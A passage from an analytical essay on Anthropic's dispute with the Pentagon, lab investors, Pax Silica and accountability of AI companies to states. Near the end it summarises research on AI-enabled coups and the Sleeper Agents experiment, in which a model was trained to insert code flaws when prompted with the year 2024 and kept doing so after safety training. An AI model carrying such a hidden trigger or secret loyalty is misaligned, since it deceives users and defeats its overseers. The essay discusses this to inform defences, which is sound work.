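Lin emphasised that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years and that the private talks had stayed polite. According to Michael's memo, the risk became unacceptable partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

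The timing can't settle the government's motive, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, since he made the threat over the contract term two days before that statement. The memo supports Lin's view, because its author had no need to mention the press if the contract was the only problem. Both motives were probably present. Lin's conclusion also depended on a legal rule that required the government to prove it would have done the same without the speech, which is hard to do when an official complained about the speech in the government's own memo.

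In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) sided with Lin and criticised officials for making "flimsy allegations" against businesses. Calvert wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, so the dispute doesn't divide people strictly by party.

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's limits were good for the country. Whether a government can lawfully punish or exclude a company doesn't settle whether the company's policy is wise. The rulings are therefore better evidence of whether the government respects the constitution than of whether Anthropic does.

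### Where the case stands

Anthropic's victory in California left the second designation in place. On 3 September, Michael said the company was still a supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Its judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the Pentagon "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

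On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The supporters appealed to coalition alignment as well as to the constitution, arguing among other things that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

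The full D.C. Circuit doesn't have to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that it would, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request for full-court review was still pending then, and the designation remained in force. The government was also likely to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), so the California victory may not last.

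### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

The other labs all accepted some version of the term that Anthropic refused. The public information about their contracts comes from OpenAI's own account of its agreement and press reports about the other two, so the comparison is incomplete.

| Lab | Uses it permits | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | All lawful uses | None known beyond the law |
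| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Reportedly, a statement that its AI isn't intended for either without appropriate human oversight |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Contract terms based largely on existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Anthropic | Most military uses, before the dispute | A prohibition on both, even where the law allows them |

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic and said it shared Anthropic's two concerns. The contract bars the Pentagon from letting the model direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a term barring intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It kept its own safeguards on the model and planned to have cleared employees involved. OpenAI argued this arrangement gave more protection than Anthropic's earlier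 contract, which had depended more on usage rules.

In an internal message, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had a point about the weapons term. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and a later secretary could rewrite the policy. OpenAI has answered such objections by saying that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed. It's hard to judge how well that would work, because outsiders have seen only parts of the contract.

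OpenAI also had some protection that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic's limit existed only in its contract, so the company probably wouldn't have known if the military had broken it. A lab that runs the model on its own system and sends its own engineers might notice a violation, though it might not refuse to continue.

Google's reported agreement gives it no right to veto lawful military decisions. In 2018, after employee protests, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. On compliance, then, xAI did best and Anthropic worst. How the companies rank on constitutional alignment is much less clear, because it depends on whether existing law protects Americans well enough and whether a private company should add protections of its own.

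### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025, while the Pentagon was still a satisfied customer, Anthropic banned companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't offer Claude, such as China and Russia. Anthropic had already refused to serve customers inside China, but Chinese companies could get around that through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore.

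The new rule depends on where the parent company is based, not on who its shareholders are. ByteDance says that international investors own about 60% of it, but its subsidiary in Singapore would still be covered because ByteDance is based in Beijing. Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. It also feared that they would use Claude's answers to train competing models.

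No American law required this ban. Anthropic later said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The ban is therefore good evidence of coalition alignment, though it also protected Anthropic by making Claude harder for competitors to copy. Less than six months after the ban, the US government gave Anthropic a label designed for foreign adversaries.

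Anthropic doesn't let a company use Claude if a Chinese company owns most of that company, but a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi can own part of Anthropic. These positions are consistent if the danger is control, since a majority stake normally gives control and a stake of a few percent doesn't. They are harder to reconcile if Anthropic objects to benefiting authoritarian governments at all.

### Arguing from investors to alignment

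People often judge a lab's loyalties by its investors. Money from an allied country makes a lab a more dependable partner if investors shape the lab's strategy, investors follow their home states, and those states' interests match those of democracies. Critics of Gulf investment accept the first two of these premises but deny the third.

The first premise is weak for most of the investors discussed so far, who have few votes and offer little that a lab can't get elsewhere. The Pentagon dispute was a more demanding test because it threatened so much money. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried, and investors raised similar concerns, but Anthropic sued anyway. Investors may not have asked it to back down, and some may have thought its reputation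 for holding firm was worth more than the contracts.

The second premise fits MGX, which a senior Emirati official chairs, much better than it fits SoftBank or SK Telecom. This is a problem for anyone who finds allied investment reassuring, because investors from democracies are freer to ignore their governments, and most of the investors that must follow their governments come from monarchies.

The third premise depends on democracies wanting the same things, which they don't always do. In June 2026 Britain lost access to Anthropic's newest models because of an American order, so the two governments' interests differed that month. A monarchy's interests don't always conflict with a democracy's, either. The UAE wants American chips badly enough that G42 removed Chinese equipment to get them.

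Even if all three premises were true, they would at most support coalition alignment. A Japanese shareholder may want the United States and Japan to stay ahead of China, but has no particular reason to care whether the Pentagon builds profiles of Americans. A lab whose investors all come from democracies could still help its own government break the law.

The premises also have to be true together. Suppose someone gives the first a 30% chance for a particular investor, the second a 70% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if both are. The chance that all three are true is then about 10% (0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105). Knowing who the investor is therefore provides little information about the lab's loyalties, which have to be judged mostly on other evidence. The 10% figure doesn't imply a 90% chance that the lab is disloyal.

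### One investor and three relationships with Washington

MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, signed a contract with OpenAI within hours, and got xAI's agreement to all lawful uses with no known dispute. Since all three companies share MGX as an investor, its ownership alone can't explain why their relations with the government differ so much.

Differences in leadership and politics look like better explanations. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign, while Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for favouring AI regulation. Anthropic's founders also regard the two limits as part of the company's purpose. The conclusion of Michael's memo listed as reasons Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press, its supposed demand to approve operations and its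 question about one of them. It didn't mention foreign shareholders, although an official looking for evidence of a security threat would have had an obvious reason to mention them.

But three cases can't settle the matter, because the labs differ in their founders, governance, income from the government and need for cash, which leaves more possible causes than companies to compare. The size of MGX's stake probably differs too, and its private agreements with each lab could give it different rights.

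OpenAI negotiated its contract while the Pentagon was losing Anthropic as a supplier, which may have helped OpenAI get terms that Anthropic couldn't. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's demand, OpenAI's contract might have been different or come much later.

The comparison also can't rule out influence that pushed all three labs in the same direction. Suppose MGX had made each of them slightly more willing to please Washington, because Abu Dhabi wants good relations with the US government. xAI would still have been the most compliant and Anthropic the least, with the same differences among the labs as if MGX had done nothing.

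Comparing one lab's policies before and after it took Gulf money avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's military usage policy contained both prohibitions from the start, before Qatar's fund bought its first shares in September 2025. In February 2026, the same month that MGX co-led a funding round, Anthropic refused to drop the prohibitions. It did give up other restrictions after taking Qatari money, but at the Pentagon's direct request. A change that a Gulf government wanted and the Pentagon didn't would be much stronger evidence of investor influence, but there is no public record of one.

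## Coalitions of democracies and the companies inside them

In October 2024, Dario Amodei described what a coalition of democracies might do. About a year later, the US government began to organise a group of states around the AI supply chain. The group resembles Amodei's idea in some ways, but its early members included two Gulf monarchies.

### How a coalition differs from an alliance or a customer list

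A coalition here means a group of states that share certain goods, set conditions for joining and can keep the goods from outsiders. The closest precedent is Cocom, a committee through which the United States and its allies agreed, from 1950 to 1994, which technologies not to sell to the Soviet bloc. One company could undo everyone else's restraint, as when Toshiba Machine of Japan illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines in the early 1980s that could make quieter submarine propellers.

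| Group | What members share | How to join | What outsiders go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military alliance (NATO) | A promise of help if attacked | Every member agrees | Protection |
| Trade bloc (the EU's customs union) | Trade without tariffs | Accept the common rules | Tariff-free sales |
| Technology coalition (Cocom) | Advanced technology and a list of what to withhold | Accept the list | The technology |
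| Customer list (ChatGPT's subscribers) | Nothing with one another | Pay and accept the seller's terms | The product |

Members of a coalition should have at least some say in whom a seller cuts off. Customers have none, though a seller's customer list can look like a coalition when the seller refuses to serve some countries and calls the rest partners.

### Amodei's entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. Democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use their lead to become militarily superior, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported their efforts to promote democracy. Eventually the adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same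 offer.

The plan works only if democracies can get ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei's main reason for thinking they can is that China is several years behind in making the most advanced chips in quantity. But even the United States relies on Dutch machines and East Asian factories for its chips, as Sebastian Mallaby pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. Several governments therefore have to keep up export restrictions for years, but the US government loosened its own when it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

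The lead also has to turn into lasting power. If two countries' models both become twice as capable every year and one country is a year ahead, its models stay twice as capable as the other's. But if better models speed up the leading country's research, so that its models improve threefold a year while the other country's still double, the advantage grows from 2 times to almost 7 times in three years (2 × 1.5³ = 6.75). Amodei seems to have changed his mind about how likely this is. In a 2024 footnote he expected the effect of AI improving AI to be "smaller than you might imagine", but in 2026 he warned of a "runaway advantage".

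Other countries must also want what the coalition offers. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that from 1953 gave nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully. India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The United States couldn't take the technology back, whereas a lab can close a foreign government's account within hours. This makes AI access safer for the coalition to give but less valuable to the country that receives it.

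Finally, the strategy depends on private labs to carry it out reliably. Amodei wrote that it would need "close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments". This premise has probably held up worst since 2024, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and the Commerce Department issued an order against its models. OpenAI, Google and xAI still work with the Pentagon, however.

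### Dangers inside the coalition

In his 2026 essay, Amodei was much more worried about the coalition's own members. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most likely to use AI to seize power, and democracies with advanced AI second. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. AI tools need very few people to run them, so an elected government could also get around the officials who would normally stop it.

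He still wanted to arm democracies with AI for all defence purposes "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would completely ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He wanted great caution with autonomous weapons, and perhaps oversight from outside the executive branch, because he feared that a handful of people could command an army of drones.

Amodei listed undemocratic countries with large data centres third, because they could seize the machines and the models running on them. He listed AI companies fourth. They know better than anyone how to use the models, and some reach tens of millions of people every day. He doubted that ordinary corporate governance was enough to control them.

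A coalition that follows Amodei's 2026 essay needs to examine how its members use AI as well as whether they hold elections. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy comes closest to such a test. The United States, Britain, Japan and the EU signed it, but it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, the activities that worry him most.

### Whether anyone can win the race

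Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI, called the entente a suicide race in 2024. He argued that AI able to match people at every mental task will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He expected that if democracies build quickly, China will too, and both will neglect safety to win. In his view, everyone loses if either side builds a system that escapes control, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

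Suppose a country values winning the AI race at 100, being beaten at 0, and losing control of AI at −1,000, whichever side causes it. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning.

| What the country does | Risk of losing control | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Lets its rival race alone | 5% | −50 |
| Races too, and adds little risk | 8% | −34 |
| Races too, and adds more risk | 10% | −55 |

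The second racer should race if doing so raises the risk from 5% to 8%, but not if it raises the risk to 10%. Both would be far better off if neither raced. Tegmark's argument is therefore strongest as a case for an agreement not to race. Whether it also justifies holding back alone depends on how much danger a second racer adds, which nobody can measure well.

Tegmark thought an agreement could grow out of self-interest. He wanted each country to require proof that an AI system is controllable before its release, much as governments already require proof that drugs and aircraft are safe. He expected the United States and China to coordinate their standards later. But one of them might release systems without waiting for that proof.

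Supporters of the entente can reply that a coalition two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety and still be first. This works only if the leading companies do slow down, and they compete with one another as well as with China. Amodei's proposal to deny China chips doesn't depend on his proposal to build quickly, so a government that accepted Tegmark's argument in full could still restrict chip sales.

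### Provoking China

A coalition that openly seeks military superiority also gives its rivals a reason to act before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to give that rival decisive power. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

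The threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. For it to work, China would have to notice that a project was close to success, and an attack would have to set the project back by more than a few months. But if sabotage does work, the entente can't keep the clear lead it needs, and if China wrongly believes it will work, there could be a war.

Even without sabotage, measures that one side sees as defensive can look aggressive to the other, which then arms itself. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay critical of Amodei, says he never discusses it. Amodei would presumably answer that China was going to compete anyway. That is likely, but how hard China competes and how much it spends on safety could still depend on what the other side does.

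American officials use milder language than Amodei, who wrote of "isolating our worst adversaries". The Tribune quoted the State Department as saying that its own coalition, Pax Silica, "is not about isolating others". That doesn't seem to have reassured Beijing. After ten Pax Silica participants signed a new agreement in November 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused them of building "an exclusive small circle". But China would probably have complained about any such group, so the article is weak evidence that this one in particular provoked Beijing.

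### When a shared network becomes a weapon

The strategy can also frighten the coalition's own members. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, examines networks that many countries rely on, such as those for payments and the internet. Traffic in these networks tends to pass through a few central points. A state with legal power over one of these points can watch what others do (the "panopticon effect") or cut them off (the "chokepoint effect").

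The paper's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian organisation that carries banks' instructions to move money. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' finances. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and Iran struggled to get paid for its oil.

The US government can use a frontier lab to obtain foreigners' data or to cut off their access. Foreign users' requests pass through the lab's computers, and an American court could order the lab to hand over records. The order of June 2026 showed how quickly the US government can cut off access. The leading labs are American, so a government that distrusts Washington gains little by switching from Claude to ChatGPT.

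Other members have chokepoints too. The Netherlands could stop ASML from shipping the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korea could hold back memory chips. Each use of a chokepoint also encourages other countries to find a way around it, as China and Russia did by setting up alternatives to SWIFT. The United States can probably threaten its partners this way only a few times before they invest heavily in their own models.

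### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. The EU signed on 25 June, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

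The declaration, attached to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), commits its signatories to very little. They "encourage", "seek" and "support" cooperation, and "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which includes frontier models. The text does not define a trusted partner or mention democracy, and it includes no vote on who may join and no penalty for members that break their commitments.

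A different version of the declaration circulated at the launch. The text in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* refers to President Trump's call for a new economic diplomacy and to networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The Japanese copy and the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* omit both references and replace "coercive dependencies" with "excessive dependencies". Negotiators may have softened the text so that countries that trade heavily with China could sign it.

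Members get a few things that outsiders don't. The National (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, announced "Pax Pass", a scheme for partners that ship AI goods through Panama, at a meeting in June 2026. Some people in member countries don't want what the group offers. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines had protested against a planned technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

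More countries, 35 in all, have signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the statement's signatories commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. Unlike Amodei's coalition, which was supposed to spread democracy, the statement spreads an American view of how to regulate companies.

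In November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They will set up five working groups but have not agreed on any immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). So Pax Silica does not yet have a joint means of excluding anyone. The United States and a few other members do that separately, through their own export controls.

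### Selling the American stack

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell it. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy, though the companies still need any export licences the law requires. The order doesn't require the buyers to be democracies. The program is meant to make other countries less reliant on technology from America's adversaries, and the foreign participants are essentially customers.

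In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with data centres, a customised ChatGPT for their citizens and a joint fund for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Few documents link investment and access so openly, although investing in Stargate's infrastructure doesn't necessarily buy shares in OpenAI.

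OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI", which it defined partly as preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI would work with the US government to decide where its technology could go. A paper on the programme's security lists among the programme's aims a coalition to promote what OpenAI calls "U.S.-built democratic AI", which would exclude a French model even if it were just as democratic.

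The UAE became the first partner, with Stargate UAE, two weeks after the launch. OpenAI already defined democratic partners very broadly. In earlier advice to the US government on export controls, it had counted "the entire world" except China and its "few allies" as democratically aligned, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*.

The labs also have agreements with individual allied governments. Britain signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July, mainly on using AI in public services. Both are statements of intent that neither side can enforce in court. Even an enforceable contract wouldn't have helped British users in June 2026, because an American company has to obey an American export order whatever it has promised abroad.

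### The Gulf members

Freedom House, an American group that assesses countries' political rights and civil liberties, has in recent years rated six of the ten San Francisco signatories as free, India and Singapore as partly free, and Qatar and the UAE as not free. A defender of the entente could say that Amodei always meant to let such countries in. His plan had a core of democracies and a widening circle of other countries that would share in the benefits.

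But the countries in Amodei's outer circle were supposed to support the promotion of democracy in exchange, and the Pax Silica texts contain no such request to Qatar or the UAE. The two countries are also not on the coalition's outer edge, since both belong to the group of ten working on how to protect sensitive technology. The EU also signed the founding declaration but isn't in that group. Canada and Taiwan, both democracies, attended the founding summit only as guests. Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status is probably why it didn't join, but it would be strange for the coalition to leave it out for long, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips.

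The Gulf states are included mainly because of what they can supply. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre costs and found that a one-year delay would cost an American site more than a doubling of electricity prices. A country that can approve and power a site a year sooner is therefore an attractive partner, and a monarchy that faces no local elections can often do so. The Carnegie researchers instead argued that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that democracies should pool their land, power and capital.

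Cold War alliances weren't purely democratic either. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949. South Korea was under authoritarian rule for most of its first three decades as an American treaty ally, and became a democracy only in 1987. Washington supported South Korea's military rulers for years, and South Koreans won free elections through mass protests, so their history doesn't show that partnership with the United States will make Abu Dhabi democratic.

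Pax Silica is best described as a coalition of American partners, most of which are democracies. It could still help democracy if it keeps the UAE from sharing technology with China. But a lab that backs it is supporting American leadership in AI, and would have to show separately that this makes anyone freer. Amodei's own ranking shows the difference, because Abu Dhabi's campus is the kind of large data centre in an undemocratic country that he warned about.

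### What South Korea gets for its chips and capital

As a democracy, South Korea is a much easier case, and few countries have contributed more. SK hynix and Samsung supply much of the memory for AI chips, and both own shares in Anthropic, as does SK Telecom. South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration on the first day. When India joined, Helberg told the meeting that the members were saying "no to weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).

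Less than four months later, in June 2026, an American order cut South Korean users off from Anthropic's two newest models within hours. South Korea was treated like a customer, with no vote on the order and no right to advance notice, and its companies' shares made no difference. The declaration doesn't give it a right to Anthropic's models either.

South Korea could in theory threaten to stop shipping memory chips to get Fable 5 back, but it seems very unlikely to follow through, because it would suffer first. It exported about $173 billion of semiconductors in 2025, roughly a quarter of its exports, so a complete halt would cost it around $14 billion a month from the start. American labs could keep using the chips they already have, and the main effect on them would be delays to new data centres. South Korea also relies on the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops there, for protection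 against North Korea.

South Korea's chips are probably more useful in slow negotiations, before anything has gone wrong. When memory chips are scarce, South Korean companies can decide whom to supply first, and their government could ask for better terms on access in return. Asia Times described the "full stack" promise as something to offer partners worried about American protectionism. South Korea could ask the United States to turn that promise into a firm commitment, such as a permanent licence for users in allied countries or 30 days' notice before a cut-off. Only the US government can make such a commitment, because it can overrule anything Anthropic or OpenAI promises.

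A commitment between allies might not last. Forethought, a research group, considered a deal in which countries such as South Korea keep supplying chips and the United States keeps supplying frontier AI. It worried that the United States might break the deal once it had AI so powerful that it no longer needed its allies. One proposed remedy is to give the allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that, and a switch that an enemy could steal would be dangerous for everyone.

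South Korea's more practical protection is its project to build national AI models, which can be useful without matching the best American ones. If losing American models for a year would cost the country $20 billion without a substitute and $5 billion with one, and there is a 5% chance of such a loss each year, the substitute is worth about $750 million a year as insurance (5% × $15 billion). OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes another kind of "sovereign AI", in which governments would work with OpenAI to adapt its models to their own languages and laws. An adapted model may well be a better assistant for Korean speakers, but it is poor insurance against an American export order, which could cover it too.

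## To whom a company working with states answers

When an American order cut South Korean users off from Anthropic's newest models, South Korea's government could ask for an explanation, but neither the US government nor Anthropic had to give one. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct and another can judge it and impose consequences. The second party therefore also needs a standard to judge by.

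Many people have only some of these. A newspaper can judge a lab but can't fine it. In June the Commerce Department had a very strong sanction, but it had never published a standard for how secure a model had to be, so Anthropic couldn't know in advance whether Fable 5 would pass.

### Who can call a lab to account

| Who | Explanation they can demand | Standard | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholders | Accounts, and a regular report on the public purpose | Financial value, balanced against the purpose | Sell, sue, vote on some matters |
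| Anthropic's founders | Whatever they need as managers | Their own view of the company's mission | Outvote other stockholders |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Information from the company and its directors | Anthropic's public purpose | Replace most of the directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | Information from the business it controls | The foundation's charitable mission | Dismiss any director |
| US government | What laws, contracts and testing agreements require | Laws and contracts, some of them vague | Block sales, cancel contracts, prosecute |
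| Courts | Evidence under oath | The law | Damages and binding orders |
| Allied governments | What their own laws require of products sold there | Their own laws | Fines and bans |
| The public | None directly | Whatever voters and customers care about | Vote governments out, stop buying |

Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. MGX could therefore sue Anthropic for failing to weigh the benefit to humanity, but a charity without shares couldn't.

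The standard that stockholders apply can also conflict with the one that governments apply. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models weren't too dangerous.

Anthropic's founders largely judge their own work, and its trustees choose their own successors, so no outsider can vote either group out. OpenAI's foundation answers to the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware. But Delaware has only about a million residents, and its voters elect one of the few officials with power over a company whose products people use all over the world.

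Allied governments have more power than June's events suggest. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue on companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion if its latest quarter's revenue were sustained for a year. But the act exempts research on models that aren't yet on the market and systems used only for national security. Much of a lab's work with its home government falls under one of these exemptions.

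In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguished people who gave an organisation its power from people affected by how it uses that power. Investors and the US government have a claim to hold the labs accountable because they gave them money and contracts. South Koreans and Europeans have a claim mostly because the labs' decisions affect them, and this kind of claim is much harder to enforce.

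### The company's veto and the government's punishment

Suppose one company makes by far the best model for defending a country against cyberattacks, and its chief executive won't let the armed forces use it in a war that the legislature has approved. Voters can't remove the chief executive, as they can the president who started the war. The company hasn't seen the secret intelligence behind the war and won't have to answer for a defeat. The company's good intentions are little protection, because a chief executive with bad ones would have the same power.

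Elon Musk has had something close to this power. In September 2022 Ukraine asked him to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and he refused. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right about the danger of escalation, but Ukraine could not appeal his decision to anyone.

If the government can punish any company that refuses its requests, it could gain powers that Congress never voted to give it. For example, an official could ask a lab to build profiles of the president's opponents, call the work lawful, and threaten to ruin the lab if it hasn't agreed by Friday. The lab might win in court a year later, but its customers would already have left. Its competitors would see this and agree quietly, and the people in the profiles might never find out.

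The law offers some protection against this. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority from Congress to do so, and the companies got their mills back.

How badly these two worries conflict depends largely on how many suppliers the government can choose from. If four labs make comparable models, the government loses some time and money when one refuses, but if only one lab can do the work, its refusal is effectively a veto. Timing also matters, because the government can plan around limits that a company states before signing a contract. By these tests, Anthropic didn't have a veto over the Pentagon, which signed with OpenAI within hours. Musk came much closer to having one, because Ukraine had no substitute for Starlink. A lab that pulled far ahead of its rivals would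 be in Musk's position, and the case for letting it set its own limits would be weaker.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country. They share Amodei's worry that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to cooperate has stopped many coups.

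Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified three dangers:

- A head of state or a company's leader could openly make AI systems loyal to one person instead of to the law.
- Someone could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone until the moment came.
- A small group could have exclusive access to much better AI for hacking, planning or designing weapons than anyone else had.

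There is some experimental evidence for secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A hidden loyalty to a person would be more complicated than a reaction to a date, but the experiment shows that a developer can't rely on standard safety training to find and remove one.

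The rest of the argument is a forecast, since nobody has attempted such a coup and present AI can't replace an army. It is still useful because it applies to both companies and governments. A chief executive could secretly build a loyalty into AI systems, or a president could openly demand one. Normally each can expose or obstruct the other, so a private agreement between them is more dangerous than a public dispute. The proposed defences include independent audits for hidden loyalties, rules against AI helping with a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems.

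### The code-breaking discoveries of 2026

Encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to undo. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but if they are large enough, no known method can recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. One common system, RSA, relies on this problem, and another relies on the mathematics of elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, published "post-quantum" replacements in 2024 that rely on different mathematics.

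At first, Anthropic published its AI-assisted discoveries in this field. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI then separately found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet, and told the US government. On 2 December the NSA, the American agency that breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, announced the discoveries with two other US agencies. It judged that the weaknesses posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades.

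A discovery can be important without being an immediate threat. The best publicly known attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ would be about 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years to finish it, but a second improvement of the same size would cut that to under an hour and a half. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a better attack exists.

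The public doesn't know how serious the real discovery is. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) collected clues from outside experts and noted that no official had named an algorithm. Several of the experts suspected elliptic curves.

### Whether the labs stopped their research

Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed sources quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive research of this kind, and a "first look" at any important findings.

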